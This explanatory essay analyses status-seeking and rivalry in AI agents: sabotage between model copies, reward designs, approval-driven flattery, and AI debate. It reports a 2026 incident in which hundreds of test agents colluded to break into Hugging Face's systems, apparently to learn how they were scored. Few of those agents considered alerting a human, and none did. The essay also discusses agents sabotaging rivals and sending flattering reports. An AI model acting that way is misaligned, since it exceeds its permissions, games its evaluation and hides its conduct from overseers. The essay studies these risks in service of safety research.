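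*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that interaction on the site either thinly imitates what people do online, without sustained exchange, or is a form of social behaviour quite unlike theirs. The agents may not have a status drive at all, since an agent that posts and never returns to see the replies can hardly be enjoying its reputation. One could look for such a drive by finding agents whose owners had given them no instructions about karma, and seeing whether they neglected their other work to get more of it.

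### Copies of the same model

Companies often run many copies of a model at once, so an AI with a status drive would probably meet its own copies more often than any human rival. Whether it would compete with them depends on whether a copy's status counts as its own.

Suppose an agent can give up 2 points to make a copy of itself either gain 5 or lose 5. The table shows how each choice would change the agent's reward if it added the copy's points to its own, ignored the copy, or treated the copy as a rival with a comparison weight of 0.5.

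| How the drive counts the copy | Helping the copy | Harming the copy |
|---|---|---|
| As itself | +3 | −7 |
| Not at all | −2 | −2 |
| As a rival | −4.5 | +0.5 |

The same motive therefore leads to teamwork or sabotage, depending on a detail that designers may not have considered. Rankings complicate this further. Suppose the company adds a second copy of the fifth assistant, and the six assistants score 78, 75, 74, 73, 72 and 70, with the two copies on 74 and 73. The copy in fourth place could pass its best source to the other, which would raise the other's score to 76 and lower its own to 71. That would move the other copy from third to second and the helper from fourth to fifth. The helper loses if each copy cares about its own place, and gains if each cares about the best place any copy holds. If they care about their average place, the helper neither gains nor loses, because the average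 stays at 3.5.

Training probably influences which of these an AI learns. If developers have copies play against each other and reward each one for winning, they teach the AI to treat a copy as an opponent, whereas rewarding a group of copies for a joint result teaches it to treat a copy more like a collaborator. A model that learned its social behaviour from human text would have few examples of how to treat a copy, because people have no copies. Even identical twins, who share their genes, have different memories, and they can still be jealous of one another.

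Copies that see each other as rivals might still cooperate, because they tend to make the same decision in the same situation. In the earlier example of mutual sabotage, two assistants with a weight of 0.5 ended up with 1.5 each instead of 5. Two exact copies that knew they would choose alike could ignore the cases where only one sabotages, so both would refrain and get 5 each. This is less reliable when the copies have different instructions or memories, since neither can be sure the other will reason the same way.

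A drive that counts every copy as itself would remove the rivalry between copies, but it would also turn them into a team against everyone else. In a group of eleven agents, a single saboteur that gives up 2 points to make one rival lose 5, as in the earlier example, gains only if its weight is above 4. If six of the eleven are copies that compare their average score with that of the other five, the same sabotage by one copy lowers the copies' average by a third of a point and the outsiders' average by one. The copies then gain at any weight above one third. A large group no longer protects against sabotage when copies don't mind which of them loses points.

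Copies of a model partly share prestige, whatever kind of status drive they have. Users rarely know which copy answered them, so they praise or blame the model. A copy that wanted their admiration would have a reason to help the other copies do well, but also to hide their mistakes. Seeking dominance would make less sense among copies, because they are equally capable and a copy would lose a lot by carrying out a threat against an equal. It would make more sense for a copy that had something the others lacked, such as more computing time or control over their tasks.

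### Cooperation in the attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on how copies behave together comes from a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

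OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Most of them were copies of one unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how their work would be scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to pass. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they wanted to find out how it worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, this seems to have mattered more to them than stealing the answers. The attack can be explained without a contest for rank, since an agent that wants to pass a test has a reason to find out how it is scored.

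The help agents gave one another is harder to explain. Agents usually shared their findings even when sharing did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. Other agents recruited them, preferring those that had little time left or thought they had already failed. One recruit promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and gave in after another agent argued that the recruit's score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds. In its reasoning, the recruit mentioned fairness and the value of the information to the others.

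A habit of helping teammates, learned from human writing or from training, explains these contributions more simply than competitive generosity does. Agents did use some of the language of status on the message board, where they congratulated one another and one offered credit in return for help. But several of the contributions would be useful only after the giver's own run had ended, when it could no longer receive any respect, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it would never see the result. Wanting to be remembered could still explain those contributions, though less simply.

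The agents also had little to compete for. One agent's pass didn't lower another's score, and nearly all of them needed the same information. They shared a goal, which in Byrnes's model removes the conflict over who leads. If OpenAI had scored them against one another, a trick they all knew would have given none of them an advantage, so each agent would have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

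A hierarchy still formed. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. Its written reasoning shows that it wanted to delegate rather than "own everything". Some agents also followed rules about who owned each shared file. When one owner didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown before replacing the file, and the owner later thanked it. Others ignored these rules, and one agent complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had overwritten its work. These quarrels were about getting the job done and don't suggest that any agent wanted to be an owner for its own sake.

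The agents didn't automatically trust each other just because they were copies. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. Their cooperation also didn't extend beyond the group. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. The agents that had protected human employees as readily as AI agents were different models, tested in a setting where a human stood to lose a job. The two results may therefore reflect the situation as much as any fixed view of who belongs to the group.

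The clearest test of rivalry between copies came when an agent that had nearly used up its budget met a new copy with the same task and far more time left. The new copy asked for the agent's notes. The agent decided that the new copy could take over the research and sent everything it had, whereas an agent that wanted to finish ahead of its copy would have kept the notes.

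## Proposals for leaving status competition out of an AI's motives

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated partly because they had little to compete for. A designer who can't rely on that could try to remove the motive to compete. Byrnes thinks that anyone who copies human social instincts into a brain-like AGI should edit them first, probably leaving out jealousy, a sense of entitlement and status competition. He doesn't expect this to make the system less able, because the strength of social drives varies enormously between neurotypical people, sociopaths and people with autism, and all three groups include smart, competent people.

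### Fixing the setting at "friend"

In Byrnes's theory, people enjoy an enemy's suffering because their friend-or-enemy setting for that person is negative. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests the simple edit of keeping the setting positive for everyone. Every other person's pleasure would then count as a gain, and neither of the two hostile rewards could occur. An apprentice who kept hearing his colleague praised might still be disappointed, but he would not come to enjoy the colleague's mistakes.

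Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies. It could care about the victims and work out that stopping the bully would help them, without wanting the bully to suffer.

Byrnes is less sure about a side effect of leaving out spite. The circuit briefly activates your own idea of a feeling when you notice that feeling in someone else. An AI that had never felt spite might have no idea of it to activate, and might mistake a man's pleasure at his rival's downfall for ordinary happiness. Byrnes says designers may therefore need to include some spite, at a very low level or only for part of the training.

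Designers could also leave spite out and fill the gap in a way that doesn't copy the brain. An AI that watched a lot of video would form concepts of human emotions, because these help to predict what people do next. The designers could then look for those concepts inside the system and label them. But if they keep adjusting the AI's reactions to fit the labels, new technologies will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop adjusting, the AI's concepts will go on changing as it learns, and its old reactions will come to mean something else. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept but leans towards continuing to adjust.

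Leaving a drive out of an AI could also remove something good. Byrnes once worried that a sense of fairness might grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, so that an AI without jealousy wouldn't care about equality. He now thinks that compassion and the enjoyment of other people's suffering come from separable circuits. He still expects side effects, and he thinks other pairs of good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

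One commenter on the notes doubts that even the friendly and hostile halves would separate. He suspects that whatever leads an AI to have allies will also lead it to have adversaries, and that a more capable system will resist attempts to keep the two apart. He gives no detailed mechanism, and Byrnes's mechanism is hypothetical.

Byrnes's own account of why people punish those who break norms gives a more specific reason to think that hostile behaviour could survive the edit. The account appears in the discussion below *Social drives 2* (2025), his essay on Approval Reward. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. Everyone has learned that people get angry at whatever they think is bad, so if Carol gets angry at a liar called Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry appeals to her. An AI could learn the same pattern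 from watching people. It would then attack Ella to impress Doris, even with its setting for Ella fixed at "friend". This would be an improvement on spite because the AI would have no reason to continue once Doris stopped noticing, but it would still harm Ella.

### How Approval Reward can bring status-seeking back

Byrnes would keep Approval Reward, mainly because he thinks honesty and helpfulness have to come from the kind of pride it produces. He also thinks that wanting real people's approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

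But he also traces the pursuit of prestige to Approval Reward. Some writers go further and treat prestige as the hidden goal behind everything else he attributes to it. He disagrees, but thinks the two theories predict more or less the same behaviour. When he gives Zoe good news, they would say he wants her to think better of him, while he would say he enjoys her happiness and her better opinion of him is incidental.

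Approval Reward also makes people want credit, which is harder to share than good feeling. Two assistants that solve a problem together can both please Hugh, but if he asks whose idea it was, each gains by claiming more of the credit, even if they like each other. Byrnes lists jockeying for credit, feigning ignorance of problems and sugar-coating among the things that go wrong when people seek credit and avoid blame.

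Even without an audience, people can get a faint version of the reward by imagining how they would look to their friends, and Byrnes guesses that many do this thousands of times a day without noticing. What they imagine their friends admiring depends on the group. Someone may come to care about an activity mostly because others care about it, and Byrnes thinks nobody can predict which activities a group will settle on. If the users whom an AI admired often talked about a leaderboard, the AI might start to care about its place there, even though its reward function had no term for rank.

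Approval Reward also influences whom people spend time with. Byrnes uses it to explain why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. Powerful people can choose their company, and being flattered feels good. Their subordinates want the approval of important people, so even those who start out frank tend to become flatterers. He notices the same urge to flatter in himself when he meets famous people he admires. An AI that could choose its users might pass the demanding ones on to another assistant. If it managed other AIs that also had Approval Reward, they would have a reason to send it flattering reports, and it would have a reason to keep the AIs that did.

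### Pride learned from people and pride grown from an interest

What the AI comes to be proud of matters a lot. Byrnes describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, Bob takes up wine because his friends and favourite celebrities think it is wonderful, and he enjoys their approval, real or imagined. In the "desire-first" way, Bob loves drinking wine, and the pride comes later.

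Byrnes expects the person-first way of learning motives to produce a conventional status drive, because the AI that wanted Hugh's approval would learn its motives that way. Designers could hope that such an AI learned honest ways of pleasing Hugh first, and then stop certain kinds of learning before it discovered dishonest ones. Byrnes doubts that they would get the chance, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

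Byrnes suggests two mechanisms for the desire-first way. In the first, wine excites Bob, so people who talk about wine excite him too, and he comes to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him want to be someone they would admire. In the second, Bob's own enjoyment leaks into his impression of what other people feel. His example is an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the final opponent in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, but gives in and watches. He then says again that he doesn't care, and the boy beams and thanks him.

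Byrnes used to explain the boy's joy as a mistake about other minds. Such a mistake would be a poor basis for an AI's motives, because a clever system would soon correct it. He now leans towards thinking that the boy's excitement and his thoughts about the other person interfere with each other in the brain. If so, the effect might persist in a very intelligent system. Byrnes is still uncertain about the mechanism and thinks it is important to settle.

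Byrnes would like to give an AI the wish to understand. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed working things out might come to take pride in being honest, clear and insightful with people. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way. His favourite plan, which he calls "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", is to have such an AI study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse.

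The desire-first way gives the AI less reason for rivalry because understanding isn't scarce. Hugh can understand a proof as well as the AI does without the AI losing anything. But the first mechanism still depends on Approval Reward, so the AI would also want clever people to think it clever. Scientists who love their subject still fight over who discovered something first, which suggests that a real interest doesn't remove the wish for credit.

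Commenters on Byrnes's notes raised related doubts. One suggested that someone who is happy to annoy people by being right may be counting on them to change their minds eventually. Another, who thinks people choose what to investigate by an unconscious calculation about status, asked how the AI would choose. Byrnes answered that the AI should also have some long-term goals, such as a good future for life, which could guide it. He argues that people can feel pride without expecting status, and cites those who stand up for a principle even though they think everyone will scorn them for it.

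*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's principles need not rest on human-like drives. They only have to produce safe behaviour in every situation where the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. On this view, a developer could worry less about which human instincts to copy and more about what the AI does when it could get away with ruining a rival's work. The essay concedes that this leaves some standard worries unanswered. For instance, an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that none of its principles forbids, or it might fake good motives during training.

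### Other rewards for the ranked assistants

The company with five research assistants can change how it rewards them without a theory of human instincts. Their scores are 78, 75, 74, 72 and 70, and the fifth assistant ranks third with 74. The table shows how three events would change that assistant's reward under the present scheme and four others.

| What the reward depends on | It gains 2 points | The rival on 75 loses 2 | All five gain 10 |
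|---|---|---|---|
| Its place in the ranking | Up one place | Up one place | No change |
| Its own score | +2 | 0 | +10 |
| The team's average score | +0.4 | −0.4 | +10 |
| Its improvement since last month | +2 | 0 | +10 |
| Whether it is in the top three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant scored against a fixed standard gains nothing by sabotaging its rivals. But applying the standard takes checkers, and the company adopted the ranking because checkers are expensive. If users award the scores instead, assistants again have a reason to flatter them. The standard also has to stay fixed. Suppose the company sets each month's pass mark at the previous month's average. With five assistants, one that takes 5 points from a rival lowers the next pass mark by 1, so the assistants have a reason to compete again even though nobody publishes a ranking.

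If the company rewards each assistant with the team's average score, an assistant that harms a teammate lowers its own reward. But it keeps only a fifth of the benefit of its own improvements, so it may leave the hard work to others. It also gains if the weakest member disappears, because the average of the remaining four is higher, at 74.75. The company could avoid both problems by rewarding the team's total instead. But an assistant's reward would then rise and fall with the work of four others, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. Under either version, no assistant has a reason to tell the checkers about a teammate's mistake. If the company ranks the team against another team, the assistants will compete with that team instead of with each other.

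A company could compare an AI assistant only with its own past performance. The assistant would then have no rival to harm, but it could do badly one month to make the next month's improvement larger, or tamper with the record. The company could instead rank the assistant only against other AIs, so that it gains nothing by outranking a human researcher. This protects the researcher only if the assistant learns the limit along with the motive. In Byrnes's theory, learning extends people's social rewards far beyond the situations that first trigger them, and an AI that learned to care about outranking other AIs might come to care about outranking people in the same way. The researcher could also be harmed indirectly if she relied on notes that the assistants were sabotaging to compete with each other.

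One proposal caps the reward for rank by giving the same bonus to every assistant in the top three. An assistant in third place would then have no reason to attack the two above it, since it already has the full bonus. The bonus would also give it no reason to improve, so the company would have to add a reward for quality. But the assistant could still gain by attacking those below it. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 points and the assistant sees a 30% chance that the one in fourth place will overtake it. Removing that threat is worth 3 points. If its lead grows and the chance falls to 1%, removing the threat is still worth 0.1 points, which is enough to motivate an agent that can do harm with almost no effort or risk.

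In a debate below Byrnes's notes, a reader proposed building AIs so averse to risk that they would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing control. Byrnes replied that this could work only while people controlled what the AI received, because an AI that could safely take what it wanted would have no reason to care about the offer. Similarly, a cap on the reward for rank discourages attacks that would use a lot of the AI's resources, but not attacks that are safe and use few.

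The guilt penalty that Hughes and colleagues tested goes further than a cap because it makes being ahead unrewarding. But with a penalty weight above 1, an agent that was ahead of everyone would do better by throwing away some of its own points. Their simple games also don't show whether the penalty would stop an agent from ruining a rival's work when it could do so secretly.

### Measuring a status drive

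Whichever scheme a developer chooses, it would help to know how strong the resulting agent's status drive is. The sabotage threshold from the formal models suggests a way to measure it. In an invented example, an agent and a rival have 10 points each. A researcher offers the agent deals in which it gives up some of its points and the rival loses 5. She repeats each offer 20 times, with a new rival each time so that the agent has nothing to avenge.

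| Price to the agent | Comparison weight at which the deal breaks even | Times accepted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Above a price of about 2.1, the agent refuses more often than it accepts. Dividing that price by the rival's loss of 5 gives a comparison weight β of about 0.41.

An agent with a weight of 0.02 would refuse every offer in the table but would still give up 1 point to destroy 100 of its rival's, so the researcher needs to include some offers in which the agent can destroy many of the rival's points by giving up very few. She should also include offers in which the agent gives up points to raise the rival's. An agent that accepts these has a negative weight, meaning that it values the rival's gains.

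She can learn more by changing the starting points. An agent that gives up points to harm a richer rival but never a poorer one dislikes being behind and shows no wish to extend a lead. To check whether the agent cares about rank or the size of the gap, she can offer the deal for 2 points, first against a rival with 11 points and then against one with 30. Accepting would put the agent ahead by 8 to 6 in the first case but leave it behind by 8 to 25 in the second. An agent that cares only about its place, and values a place at more than 2 points, would accept the first deal and refuse the second. One that follows the comparison formula would make the same choice both times. As a control, she can offer to destroy points that belong to nobody. An agent that also gives up points for this is probably not competing with anyone.

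The results mean little if the agent doesn't care about the points, or if it is a language model that plays the role of a competitor whenever it sees two scores side by side. The researcher could avoid this by hiding the offers in ordinary work, as in the proposed experiment with two copies of a language model, and using scores from checkers to measure both what the agent gives up and the harm it does. A capable agent might still recognise a test and refuse every offer, which would look like a weight of zero. She could first check that her method can detect a drive at all by trying it on the copy trained with a weight of 0.5 and seeing whether it measures 0.5.

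### Reasons to keep some rivalry

Developers may not want to remove all competitive motives from an AI, and commercial pressure may keep them from doing so. Byrnes expects that in a world with many AGIs, this pressure would favour replacing generous AGIs with ruthlessly competitive ones.

Ranking can also raise effort, as it did for the students who decoded numbers, and competitive generosity can benefit a whole village. But the students' fixed wage gave them no reason to work, so the ranking supplied one. An AI rewarded for the quality of its answers already has a reason to work, so ranking might add less.

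Comparisons are also useful as measurements, because most users would find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one answer out of 100. The company could ask users to compare each new answer with an old one from a fixed collection, which would keep this advantage without setting the assistants against each other. An assistant would still try to beat the old answers, but it couldn't gain by making them worse, provided that it had no access to the collection.

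"AI safety via debate," a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, proposes using rivalry to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who rewards whichever argues better. One debater's win is the other's loss, as with a comparison weight of 1. Irving and colleagues hoped that a debater who lies would give its opponent an easy way to win, making honesty the best strategy. The rivalry is useful because the debaters can do nothing to each other except argue. If one could also edit the other's notes, it might win without exposing any lies.

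Debate depends on a judge who can tell when a debater has exposed a lie. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, models facing elimination boasted far more on tasks without a checkable answer, and a judge who mistook boasting for strength would reward it. The debaters also have to want to win. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's imaginary optimist suggests debate might work with AIs that are eager to please rather than ruthless. The pessimist replies that an AI that wants the judge to feel "seen and helped" doesn't want to win a debate, so the method would fail for a different reason.

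Rewarding debaters for wins would give them a reason to try, but Macé and colleagues warn that training on relative success can select for spite. A developer could keep the debaters away from other work and use the pricing test to see whether they accept a loss to harm agents they aren't debating.
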